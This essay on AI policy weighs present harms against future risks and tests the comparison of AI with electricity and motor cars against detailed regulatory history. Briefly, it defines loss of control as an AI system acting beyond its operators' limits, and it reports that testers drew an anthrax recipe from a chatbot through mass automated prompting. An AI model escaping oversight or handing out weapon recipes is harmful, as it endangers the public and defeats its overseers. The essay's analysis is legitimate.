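# Present Harms, Future Risks and the Comparison of AI with Electricity and Motor Cars

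## The two disputes and the terms they use

A government with a fixed budget for limiting the damage artificial intelligence (AI) does has to decide how to spend it. It can hire auditors to reduce harm that people already suffer, by checking the algorithms that rank job applicants and assess welfare claims for discrimination and wrongful refusals. Or it can hire scientists to help prevent a disaster that may never happen, by testing the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user to make a biological weapon.

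Governments, researchers and companies disagree about whether to work first on AI's present harms or its future risks. In a related dispute, some people think governments can handle AI as they handled electricity and motor cars, by letting the technology spread and making rules for each problem after it appears. Others think some of AI's dangers would cause harm before anyone could respond.

The United Kingdom faced a version of the budget choice in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers announced in the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would study the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told Parliament that his department dealt with bias and discrimination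 elsewhere, including through the fairness innovation challenge. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that he was "deeply concerned". Another objection, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was that the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts bias, discrimination and loss of privacy among AI's well-established harms. Kyle cited the same review for its warning that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

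Both kinds of work are expensive. By May 2026 the British institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. Tests run on a small computing budget can understate what a model can do, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

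Auditing has its own difficulties, as New York City has found. In *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* (2025), Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the city's consumer and worker protection agency, described a law that bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The state comptroller judged the agency's enforcement of that law "ineffective" in December 2025, citing how it handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) noted, so auditors cannot check a welfare algorithm if nobody reports it to them.

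### Present harms and future risks

*Present harms* are damage from AI systems already in use. One example is a hiring tool marking down disabled applicants. Another, from Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, is a facial recognition system letting the authorities follow people's movements.

*Future risks* are risks of severe damage that has not yet occurred but that more capable AI might cause. One is that someone uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon and kills large numbers of people with it. Another is a severe *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' limits in ways they cannot promptly stop or correct. The British minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts take that possibility seriously.

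A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death or damage on a national or global scale. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, so a government can prepare for future risks without taking a view on extinction.

In practice the boundary between present and future is not sharp. The British institute also works on fraud and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, both of which are happening now. Its remit covers crime and national security but not discrimination, which only roughly matches the division between future and present.

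People who would put present harms first usually argue that those harms are certain and that resources are scarce. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommended that policymakers and researchers give most of their time to urgent harms, partly on the ground that companies were not close to building AI that could threaten humanity. That forecast soon looked outdated. According to The Star, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept a model called Mythos from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. The British institute then found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would need. The argument about scarce resources does not depend on the forecast, though it is weaker without that support.

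The opposite case starts from the size of the possible loss. In *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares AI with asteroids. NASA has spent $150 million a year on finding and tracking large asteroids, although a collision is very unlikely. The comparison supports spending something on AI risk but gives little help with the amount, because astronomers can count asteroids and work out their orbits, and nobody can do the equivalent for AI. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Price asks why society should not care about both kinds of risk and recommends a joined-up approach, but grants that someone still has to divide the money.

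### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Much of the literature describes this disagreement as between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers who use these labels often conflate several distinctions. One guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced, so the first definition depends on date and the second on technology.

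They separated four dimensions, each a matter of degree. *Capabilities* is how advanced the AI is. *Impacts* is when the effects on society arrive and how far into the future they reach. *Certainty* is how well anyone understands the effect, and *extremity* is how large it could be. The analysis rests on a handful of published definitions, so it is better read as clarifying language than as measuring what researchers believe. But it is easy to check against cases, and the table below places the four examples from the previous section on each dimension.

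| Example | How capable the AI is | When the impact comes | How certain it is | How extreme it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool that marks down disabled applicants | Narrow systems already on sale | At once | High | Serious for each applicant, rarely catastrophic |
| Facial recognition that tracks people | Systems already in use | Tracking now, changed norms of privacy over decades | High for the tracking, low for the later effects | From one person's liberty to a whole society's |
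| Biological attack planned with a model's help | Today's best models, or somewhat better ones | Possibly soon | Disputed | Catastrophic |
| Severe loss of control | More advanced systems, though how much more is disputed | Unknown | Disputed | Catastrophic, possibly existential |

The examples change order from column to column, so "near-term" and "long-term" can't be the two ends of one scale. Facial recognition is an old technology by AI standards, yet its deepest effects on privacy may come long after a biological attack that a current model made easier. The biological case is "near-term" in capability but "long-term" in extremity. In May 2026 The Star described British government testers getting a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax after sending it thousands of automated prompts. The model that produced the recipe already existed, though a recipe is still far from an attack.

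The two labels therefore refer to clusters of problems. Problems with current systems also tend to be well understood and immediate, while those with advanced systems tend to be speculative and very large. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that research organised around these clusters would neglect problems that fit neither, such as injustices that today's algorithms might make permanent.

They also thought that the labels hid the real reasons for disagreement. Some of those reasons are moral, such as whether people alive today, or the worst off among them, have a special claim to help. Others are factual, such as how fast AI will advance and whether work done now can affect what happens later. In one exchange, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which few experts expected it soon. Bostrom's argument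 did not assume that it would come soon, so the survey could not settle their disagreement, which was about whether work on the problem was worth doing yet.

### The comparison with electricity and cars

Economists call inventions on the scale of electricity *general-purpose technologies*. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for such a technology: it spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps getting better and cheaper for its users, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes. Electricity meets all three. It lit homes and drove factory machinery, its cost fell for decades, and it made radio and the domestic refrigerator possible. The motor car is a less clear case, and some economists would choose the internal combustion engine instead. This matters little for policy, because people who compare AI with cars are interested in how governments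 came to manage a dangerous machine that almost everyone wanted.

Writers and officials have drawn the comparison in many versions since 2017. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the motor car, caused harm as they spread.
2. People identified the harm.
3. Governments then brought it under control at acceptable cost.
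4. AI is similar to those technologies in the respects that matter.
5. Therefore governments can let AI spread, identify its harms and control them at acceptable cost.

The policy in the conclusion is *control after identification*: letting a technology spread and making rules for each problem once it has shown itself.

Premises 1 to 3 are historical and can be tested against records of accidents, laws and death rates. Premise 3 also contains a value judgement about the burden of control, which includes both what companies spend to comply and the harm people suffer during the *control lag*, the time between the first recognisable harm and the point at which a rule or remedy reduces it. Two people could agree on every date and casualty figure in the history of the car and still disagree about whether that burden was acceptable.

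The argument depends most on premise 4, which is the premise about AI. AI could be a general-purpose technology and still not satisfy it, because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria describe how a technology spreads and what it does for growth. They don't cover whether its harms appear early, stay small enough to survive and allow time for a remedy, which are among the conditions for control after identification.

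### How the disputes connect

Anyone who accepts the whole argument has less reason to spend money on dangers that have not appeared, since there will be time to deal with them when they do. Noema explicitly argues that there would be several "natural checkpoints" before any existential disaster, where researchers could reduce the danger by dealing with tangible problems. It concludes that society need not make existential risk a global priority in its own right. This holds only if the checkpoints exist and people notice them in time, which is the same claim as premise 4.

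A person can hold one of these views without the other. A campaigner may care most about facial recognition and have no faith in waiting, because lost privacy may not return. A security official may worry a great deal about biological attacks yet doubt that anyone can write sensible rules for an attack nobody has seen. That official might fund vaccines and hospital capacity to build *resilience*, a society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, instead of trying to keep dangerous technology out of people's hands. The Brookings essay ranked present harms above future risks because it judged advanced AI to be remote. It put little trust in cleaning up afterwards, and held that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached general intelligence.

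### Kinds of rule

A *before-the-fact rule*, usually a testing, licensing or approval requirement, applies before anyone sells or uses a product. An *after-the-fact rule*, such as liability, a recall or a fine, provides a remedy once harm has occurred. Governments can usually use both. The economist Steven Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor safety regulation is necessarily better and that using them together is generally an advantage.

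Rules also differ in what they apply to. *Use-based regulation* applies to what people do with AI, such as hiring or lending. *Model-based regulation* applies to the AI model itself and its developer, whatever the use. In practice, it is aimed at *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made an early case for such rules on grounds of public safety.

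Both use-based and model-based rules can apply before or after harm occurs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that many use-based rules are pre-emptive. New York's hiring law, for example, requires an audit before the tool is used. Prosecuting a fraudster who used a chatbot is also use-based, but it happens after the fact. California's SB 1047, a model-based bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, contained both pre-emptive and after-the-fact rules. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), it would have required developers to submit safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It would also have let the attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

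Each target has known weaknesses. A threshold based on computing power can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and would almost certainly have fallen outside the California bill. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds that the same threshold could cover climate modelling.

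Use-based rules can apply very widely. Under a Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, a firm might have had to write an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late to prevent faults that arise in training, which a model's users can do little to detect. For these reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large developers as companies, for example those spending over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Their proposal is closer to model-based than to use-based regulation, since it also applies regardless of what the customer does with the product.

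Control after identification is a policy about when governments make rules, and it does not commit them to after-the-fact remedies. A government can wait until a harm is evident and then require every later product to pass a test before sale. New York did something similar when it made audits of hiring tools compulsory after evidence of discrimination had emerged.

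## How electricity was brought under control, 1880s to 1930s

New York's first electric street lights came on in 1880. They were arc lamps, which produce an intense light by driving a current across the gap between two carbon rods. By 1886 more than 1,500 lit the streets, according to the City University of New York. They ran on high voltages mainly because that was cheap, as Thomas Edison explained in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889). Companies put forty lamps on one wire, and each lamp needed 50 volts, so the wire carried 2,000. Four wires with ten lamps each would have needed only 500 volts per wire, but two and a half times as much copper.

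Lighting companies also saved money by hanging their wires from poles instead of burying them, as Edison had done with his rival low-voltage system. The companies rarely shared poles, and telegraph, telephone and alarm firms hung their own wires over the same streets. A broken telegraph wire that touched a lighting wire could carry a deadly current to the pavement.

### Burying New York's wires

The state legislature tried to deal with the wires well before the deaths that made them notorious. An 1884 law ordered companies in cities of 500,000 people or more to put every wire underground by 1 November 1885. Days before the deadline they had moved very little, as the New York Advertiser reported in *Electric Wires in the Streets*. The legislature accepted that the date was impossible, and in 1885 it set up a board to plan underground conduits, then called subways. In 1887 it handed the job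 to a Board of Electrical Control, which could give companies 90 days to take down their overhead wires once a conduit was ready.

Companies resisted in court. According to CUNY, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of the telegraph company Western Union, won an injunction whenever the city tried to make them bury wires. The federal Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York upheld the laws in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York* in April 1889, more than three years after the first deadline.

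That autumn the wires killed six people in New York in about five weeks, according to *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889*. Brown, an electrical engineer and campaigner, listed a fruit dealer and the superintendent of a power company among the dead. The last victim was John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, who died on 11 October in a tangle of wires above a lunchtime crowd. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) quotes a newspaper's description of sparks flying about his feet. Two weeks later the magazine *Judge* printed a cartoon of the wires titled "An Unrestrained Demon", which Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) reproduces as evidence of how frightened people had become.

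Mayor Hugh Grant ordered the removal of badly insulated wires, and on the night of 14 October two lighting companies shut down more than a thousand lamps. The companies then won an injunction that stopped the city from cutting wires without first giving them notice and time for repairs. The New York Supreme Court overturned the injunction on appeal in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889), holding that a badly insulated lighting wire over a street was a public nuisance and that officials could therefore remove it at once. The companies blamed the Board of Electrical Control for refusing them repair permits, but the judges answered that a company denied a permit could have sued for one. A concurring judge added that the companies had incorporated under a general law of 1848, when probably nobody had imagined using electricity in this way.

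Burying the remaining overhead wires took years. By 1918, responsibility had passed among five city bodies, according to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. *Wired Cityscapes in New York City*, from the minor travel site Geographic Guide, dates the removal of Manhattan's last overhead wires to 1904. No other source at hand gives an end date.

### The battle of the currents

Much of the evidence about these deaths came from people with something to sell. Edison's system used direct current, which flows one way, while his rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Transformers can raise the voltage of alternating current so that it travels long distances along thin wires, then lower the voltage before the current enters a house. No such device existed for direct current at the time, so it needed thick copper wires and a power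 station close by.

Harold P. Brown opened the campaign against alternating current with a letter to a newspaper about three deaths in one spring, the first that of a boy who had touched a loose telegraph wire. The Edison archive catalogues it as *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post, June 5th, 1889*, but *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) dates it to 1888. Brown then experimented on animals in Edison's laboratory, killed a dog with alternating current before an audience at Columbia College, and helped supply New York State with Westinghouse generators for its first electric chair. In August 1889 the *New York Sun* printed 45 letters showing that Edison's company and another competitor of Westinghouse had been helping him.

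Edison wanted to ban alternating current and cap direct current at 600 or 700 volts, limits his own network already met. He opposed burying high-voltage wires because he believed their insulation would fail and the current would reach manholes, houses and shops. The New York Sun reported in *Edison Predicted It* that the president of the city's Board of Health had come to support limiting the current. Westinghouse proposed a rule that suited him just as well, under which current could enter homes only if a transformer separated it from the main lines.

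Edison's warning about the danger of alternating current to the body had some basis. Physiologists have since confirmed that at mains frequency it disturbs the heart at a lower level than direct current does. But a 2,000-volt wire carrying either kind of current could kill, and transformers and better insulation made alternating current usable in homes. By 1917, alternating current made up more than 95% of the electricity generated in the United States. A ban on alternating current in 1889 would have outlawed the system that the country came to depend on. That is a fair argument for waiting for better evidence, but a weaker one for leaving bare wires over a street, since both camps agreed that those wires killed people.

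The same partisanship made the statistics unreliable. Brown counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in the whole country in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and thought his list was little more than half complete. In February 1890 the Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* reported a correspondent's count of 116 deaths since 1880, including 25 in New York in the past two years. It put the national total for those two years at only 44, although Brown had counted 42 in 1888 alone and expected more in 1889. Hughes notes that when Brown publicly blamed 30 deaths on alternating current, Westinghouse's agents investigated and accepted that it might have caused only one of them. The figures support a toll in the dozens each year but are too poor to show when it began to fall.

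### How insurers built a system of testing

Fire was the other early danger, and insurers noticed it quickly. By 1881 one insurer had counted 23 electrical fires in 65 New England textile mills. That October the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, published a standard for lighting wires and lamps. Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) identifies it as the ancestor of today's American wiring code. Insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules, as Clarke and Cooke (2022) noted in *The 'Old AI'*, a study of possible lessons for AI from early electricity regulation.

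Insurers lost money whenever a building burned, so they had a financial reason to prevent fires. No comparable group lost money when a wire killed a pedestrian, and Brown complained that companies hushed up such accidents. This probably helps explain why there was a written standard for fire safety within a couple of years of the first commercial lighting, while controlling street wires took legislation and a long court fight.

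Insurers could not determine from written rules whether a particular switch was safe. William Merrill, a young electrical inspector for Boston's insurers, proposed testing equipment before it was released to the public, but his employers turned him down. He got his chance at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, where miles of untried wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fair and brought Merrill in to inspect it. They insured it, partly because of his inspections, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, which Merrill later founded.

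Merrill opened his laboratory in 1894 above a fire patrol station, with money from insurers and some manufacturers. The first report, in March, covered an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof insulation. Merrill found that it resisted fire but absorbed moisture and did not insulate. In 1895 his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

The process became more demanding as the laboratory grew. A manufacturer applied and sent samples, and engineers tried to make them fail by heating, dropping, corroding or exploding them. A council of outside experts then reviewed the findings. About half the products passed. From 1906 those that did could carry a label, and inspectors visited the factories to check that later batches matched the sample. By 1923 the laboratory was issuing 50 million labels a month.

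In 1917 Underwriters Laboratories stopped relying on insurers' money and began to fund itself from manufacturers' fees. This gave it a reason to please manufacturers, which it tried to offset by charging the same whether a product passed or failed. A test that ended in weeks also could not reveal a disease that takes decades to appear. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work helped to make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos slowed fires, but inhaling its dust later proved deadly.

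### From rival codes to enforceable law

By 1895 the United States had five conflicting wiring codes, so a factory could satisfy one insurer and break the rules of another. In March 1896 representatives of the interested trades met in New York to agree on a single code. Minutes published by Mike Holt Enterprises, which trains electricians, list Merrill, insurers, architects, fire engineers, two telegraph companies, and General Electric and Westinghouse, which had been rivals in the battle of the currents.

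Their committee took the requirements it judged best from the five codes and from German and English rules, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. It sent its draft to more than 1,200 reviewers in the United States and Europe, according to PASS National, and revised it using their comments. The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the result in place of its own rules and published it in 1897 as the *National Electrical Code*.

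The code has never had legal force of its own. As ESFI's *The National Electrical Code (NEC)* explains, a state or city makes it binding by passing a law that requires builders to follow it, and a local authority then inspects the work. An owner who ignored the code risked a higher premium or no insurance, and was also breaking the law once the city had adopted it. Cities got a detailed technical standard without having to write one, and its writers could revise it without waiting for legislatures. But safety depended on where people lived, because each place chose when to adopt the code and how strictly to inspect.

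### Utility commissions and the price of electricity

The prices companies charged were a separate problem from safe wiring. Power stations and cables are expensive to build, but once they are built, each extra customer costs little to serve. Two firms with cables in the same street therefore duplicate most of their costs, and one usually drives out or buys the other. In New York, the Edison company and the dominant gas company merged in 1900.

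State governments responded by accepting the monopoly and regulating it. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had asked for this in 1898. He preferred a state regulator and a protected territory to competition, or to city politicians who could sell a rival franchise. Reformers also wanted regulation, but to stop overcharging. Wisconsin and New York gave commissions power over electricity companies in 1907. New York's governor, Charles Evans Hughes, had earlier led a state investigation of its utilities. Most other states followed within about a decade.

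A commission typically gave one company the right to supply an area and obliged it to serve everyone there at published prices. It then worked out how much revenue the company could collect:

*permitted revenue = running costs, depreciation and taxes + (permitted rate of return × value of the company's capital)*

Suppose a company had $10 million of plant and $2 million a year in costs, and the commission allowed a 6% return on its plant. The commission would then set prices so that the company collected $2.6 million a year. This formula stopped a monopolist from charging as much as customers would pay, but it also rewarded companies for exaggerating the value of their plant. Companies and commissions fought over that valuation for decades.

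State commissions had no power beyond their borders, so none could do much to regulate the finances of the holding companies that bought up utilities in many states in the 1920s. Several of these companies collapsed after the crash of 1929, including Insull's. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up the largest structures, as Interest.co.nz recounts. That same year, Congress gave a federal commission authority over wholesale electricity sales between states.

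### Whether governments regulated "the uses, not the technology"

People who oppose general AI laws often cite this history. The Spectator Australia argues that industrial countries never comprehensively regulated electricity as a technology, and that doing so would have been foolish. Harvard law professor Noah Feldman takes nearly the opposite view. *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity* (Jones, 2024) quotes him calling electricity "probably the most regulated industry in U.S. history". There is evidence for both views, because different bodies regulated different parts of the system.

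| Part of the system | Main American rules | Who applied them |
|---|---|---|
| Generation and supply | City franchises from the 1880s, state commissions from 1907, federal law from 1935 | City councils, then commissions |
| Street wires | New York's laws of 1884, 1885 and 1887 | City boards and courts |
| Wiring in buildings | Insurers' rules from 1881, the national code from 1897 | Insurers, then local inspectors |
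| Appliances and fittings | Laboratory tests from 1894, labels from 1906 | Mostly voluntary, with pressure from insurers |
| Prices | State commissions from 1907 | Commissions and courts |

As The Spectator Australia says, no single American law covered all of this. But the slogan is wrong about electricity, because governments and insurers mostly regulated the equipment and the companies. Hardly any row in the table concerns what customers did with electricity. The wiring code applied to a circuit whether it ran a lamp or a lathe, and the commissions regulated suppliers regardless of what their customers plugged in. Some requirements did vary with the setting, and later codes were stricter for theatres and hospitals.

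Britain also created safety powers without waiting for a series of deaths. Its Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which Edison praised, let the Board of Trade write safety regulations that bound a supplier as if they were part of its licence. The act also let local authorities buy out a company after 21 years. Investors disliked this so much that Parliament doubled the period in 1888, but their objection was to the ownership terms, so it is little evidence of how burdensome the safety rules were.

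### How long control took

New York took at least five years to start controlling the danger of shocks from its street wires. The legislature had recognised the danger by 1884, but the city began to remove wires in earnest only in late 1889. The delay was about twenty years if measured to the end of wire burial in Manhattan. Controlling shocks inside the home took longer still. It was 1975 before the national code required the fast-acting cut-offs that now protect American bathroom sockets.

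The lag for fire depends on which remedy is counted. Insurers had rules within months of the first reported mill fires, but a national code took 16 years and product labels took 25. All these estimates end when a rule was made or enforced, because the early records are too incomplete to show when deaths or fires declined.

The country could withstand the delay because electricity killed relatively few people. The highest estimate in the Auckland Star's report was about 200 deaths nationwide in the 1880s. Each accident killed one person or a few, usually in plain view, and left a wire that an inspector could examine. A Distillations review of the historian Ernest Freeberg's *The Age of Edison* notes that nothing stopped the spread of electric light. The rules for motor vehicles had to deal with a far larger number of deaths.

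### Clarke and Cooke's lessons for AI

Clarke and Cooke spent about two weeks on this history and drew several lessons from it. Accidents create openings for regulation, which companies use to hurt their competitors, as Edison's did. Technical experts have most influence early, before the rules are settled. Help may come from unexpected groups, such as insurers. Regulation can also speed up a technology, as in Britain, where the public grid, begun in 1926, brought the electricity industry level with American practice within nine years. They suggested that household meters and fuses, which measure and limit everyone's use of electricity, offer a precedent for monitoring the computing power used in AI.

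They also warned readers that neither had a background in history, and that Clarke thought the study more likely than not to contain an important error. It contains at least one. They described New York's burial rules as a response to accidents such as the death of the lineman Feeks, but the first of those laws was passed five years before he died. They also dated Underwriters Laboratories' safety mark to 1898, while the organization's own history dates it to 1906.

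The law on overhead wires already existed when the deaths of 1889 made the city enforce it. The first mistake, treating the deaths as the law's cause, changes the lesson, since officials could act within days partly because the legislature had already settled what companies owed the public and which board was in charge.

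## How motor cars were brought under control, 1890s to the present

Britain regulated motor vehicles before it had motor cars. The Locomotives Act of 1865 applied to heavy steam engines that pulled loads along public roads. It limited them to 2 miles an hour in towns and 4 in the country, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1878, several years before the first practical petrol cars, but someone still had to walk 20 yards ahead to help approaching horses and carriages.

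When light cars arrived from France and Germany in the early 1890s, they were put in the same legal class as the steam engines. Politicians complained that this practically prohibited the cars. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

The red-flag law held back cars, which Parliament had not foreseen when it passed the law, and it is now a standard example of regulation that stifles an invention. But Parliament lifted it within a few years of the first imported cars. Britain and the United States took far longer to deal with most of the dangers that cars later created.

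### Rules for drivers and roads

Mary Ward of Belfast died in 1869 after falling from a steam carriage. The first pedestrian death came on 17 August 1896, three days after the new British act received royal assent, when a car giving demonstration rides at London's Crystal Palace hit Bridget Driscoll. Guinness World Records' *First person killed by a car* puts its speed at 4 miles an hour, so even the old speed limit for country roads would not have prevented her death. The coroner reportedly hoped it would never happen again. Three years later Henry Bliss, aged 69, became the first American known to have died after being hit by a car, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*.

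People who compare AI with cars, as Bill Gates did in 2023, are usually thinking of the rules introduced after cars arrived. In 1904 Britain introduced vehicle registration and driving licences and raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour, but it did not test drivers. In 1930 Parliament required drivers to be insured against injuring other people and abolished the speed limit for cars. Four years later, when road casualties were at a record high, it brought in a 30-mile-an-hour limit for built-up areas and a compulsory driving test.

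In the United States each state made its own rules. Connecticut passed the first statewide speed limit for cars in 1901, and New York began registering them the same year. Cities had to deal with crowded junctions, and Cleveland installed an early electric traffic signal in 1914. Rhode Island began requiring both a licence and a driving test in 1908. Other states followed slowly. Nix, writing for History.com, found that by 1930 only 24 states required a licence and 15 a test. According to the Federal Highway Administration, all states required a licence from 1954 and a test from 1959. By then, crashes were killing about 36,000 Americans a year.

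Compulsory insurance spread even more slowly. *Auto Liability Under Compulsory and Financial Responsibility Laws* records that Massachusetts required it from 1927, but New York only from 1957 and North Carolina from 1958. Insurance pays victims after a crash and does little by itself to make cars safer. Fire insurers had pushed makers of electrical equipment to submit it for testing, but motor insurers put no comparable pressure on carmakers.

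### Why the car itself escaped regulation until 1966

Until the 1960s, American road safety policy dealt with roads and drivers and largely ignored vehicle design. Weingroff (2021), in *A Moment in Time*, a history published by the Federal Highway Administration, attributes this partly to the car industry, which supported better roads and more skilful drivers while making its cars bigger and faster. Safety campaigners often blamed "the nut behind the wheel", which made education and punishment the obvious remedies and gave little reason to redesign the car.

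Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked that reasoning in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. He described every serious crash as two collisions. The car hits something, and then the people inside hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. A driver's mistake may cause the first collision, but the design of the interior does much to determine whether anyone survives the second. Nader's argument therefore did not depend on drivers being careful. He told senators that even a drunk driver should have a "second line of defense", and so should anyone in that driver's path.

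He also had evidence that drivers were not especially reckless. Researchers at the federal Bureau of Public Roads had found that most crashes involved normally responsible people driving near the limits of their ability. The book's best-known target was General Motors' Corvair, which he said was prone to skid and roll over. A federal study in 1972 found that the early Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars of its time, but the case for protecting people in the second collision did not depend on that example.

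Carmakers had commercial reasons to resist. Ford marketed safety features in 1956, and when the model sold poorly, the industry stopped using safety as a selling point. A single company that spent money on safer interiors might lose customers to a cheaper or more stylish rival. A rule for every company would remove that disadvantage, but the four large American manufacturers at first opposed federal action, according to the University of Delaware Library's guide to the 1966 legislation.

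Poor data made it easier to keep blaming drivers. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the safety acts in 1966, he said that nobody knew for certain whether more crashes came from faulty brakes, soft road edges, drunk drivers or deer. The National Safety Council put road deaths in 1965 at 49,000, about 2,000 more than the figure in today's federal series. The federal government's detailed census of fatal crashes goes back only to 1975. Without such records, it was hard to show how often a particular car part had killed someone, or whether changing it would help.

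### The scandal and the safety acts

A Senate subcommittee began hearings on road safety in March 1965. Shortly before Nader's book appeared, General Motors hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find material to discredit him. They questioned his friends and relatives about his politics and private life. In February 1966 two men followed him into a Senate office building, and a guard reported them. The subcommittee's chief counsel told its chairman that the incident had made a strong safety bill almost certain to pass.

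He was right, and senators summoned the president of General Motors, James Roche, who apologised before television cameras that March. The book became a bestseller. After seven hearings by the Senate Commerce Committee with another 40 witnesses, Congress passed a law "much more rigorous" than the bill Johnson had sent it, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). The House voted for it by 365 to 0. A trade newspaper complained that the law stripped the industry of its freedom, but a Ford vice president who had represented the manufacturers called it "constructive legislation".

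About 1.49 million Americans died on the roads between 1900 and the end of 1965. Deaths in New York's overhead wires in 1889 had prompted the city to act within days, but road deaths came in small numbers every day and people had grown used to them. It took a scandal about a company's conduct to bring about legislation.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act let the federal government set minimum standards for every new car. Its companion, the Highway Safety Act, funded and guided state programmes for roads and drivers. The first vehicle standards came into force in 1968, and the agency that enforces them became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1970. Each standard sets a level of performance or requires a piece of equipment. Manufacturers certify that their cars comply, and the government does not approve each model before sale. Cars must meet the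 standards before they are sold, but Congress adopted this approach long after the harm was obvious.

The 1966 act also made manufacturers notify owners when they found a safety defect, and a 1974 amendment made them repair it free of charge. Recalls catch faults that nobody foresaw when writing the standards, but only after someone notices a pattern of failures. Owners who ignore the notice keep driving defective cars.

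### Seat belts and drink-driving

Seat belts are a good case for measuring delay because engineers knew about them well before most people wore them. Ford offered lap belts in its 1956 safety campaign. In 1959, Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest. Federal standards required belts in new American cars from 1968, but most people did not wear them.

Regulators tried to solve this with engineering. Many cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device so much that Congress barred the agency from requiring it that year. The Australian state of Victoria had already made wearing belts compulsory in 1970. Britain did so for front seats in 1983, and New York became the first American state with such a law in 1984.

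American seat belt use had reached only 66% by about 1990 and was 91% by about 2020, according to an anniversary video from NHTSA. Counting from Volvo's belt, it took roughly 30 years for two-thirds of people to wear belts and about 60 years for nine in ten. Manufacturers caused some of the delay before 1968, but after that the main obstacles were drivers' habits and legislators' reluctance to override them. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that belts and air bags have prevented 425,000 deaths since regulators first required them.

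Drink-driving followed a similar course. Police had long been able to arrest drivers who were plainly drunk, but drunkenness was hard to prove without an agreed limit and a reliable test. In 1967 Britain set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and gave police roadside breath tests to enforce it. In the United States, that limit or a stricter one was not in force in every state until the mid-2000s, and Congress had to threaten to withhold road funding from states that refused.

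### Why the death rate fell further than deaths

FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives the official figures for deaths and distance driven for every year up to 2024. The figures for 2025, the latest full year, come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). The last column of the table shows deaths divided by census estimates of the population.

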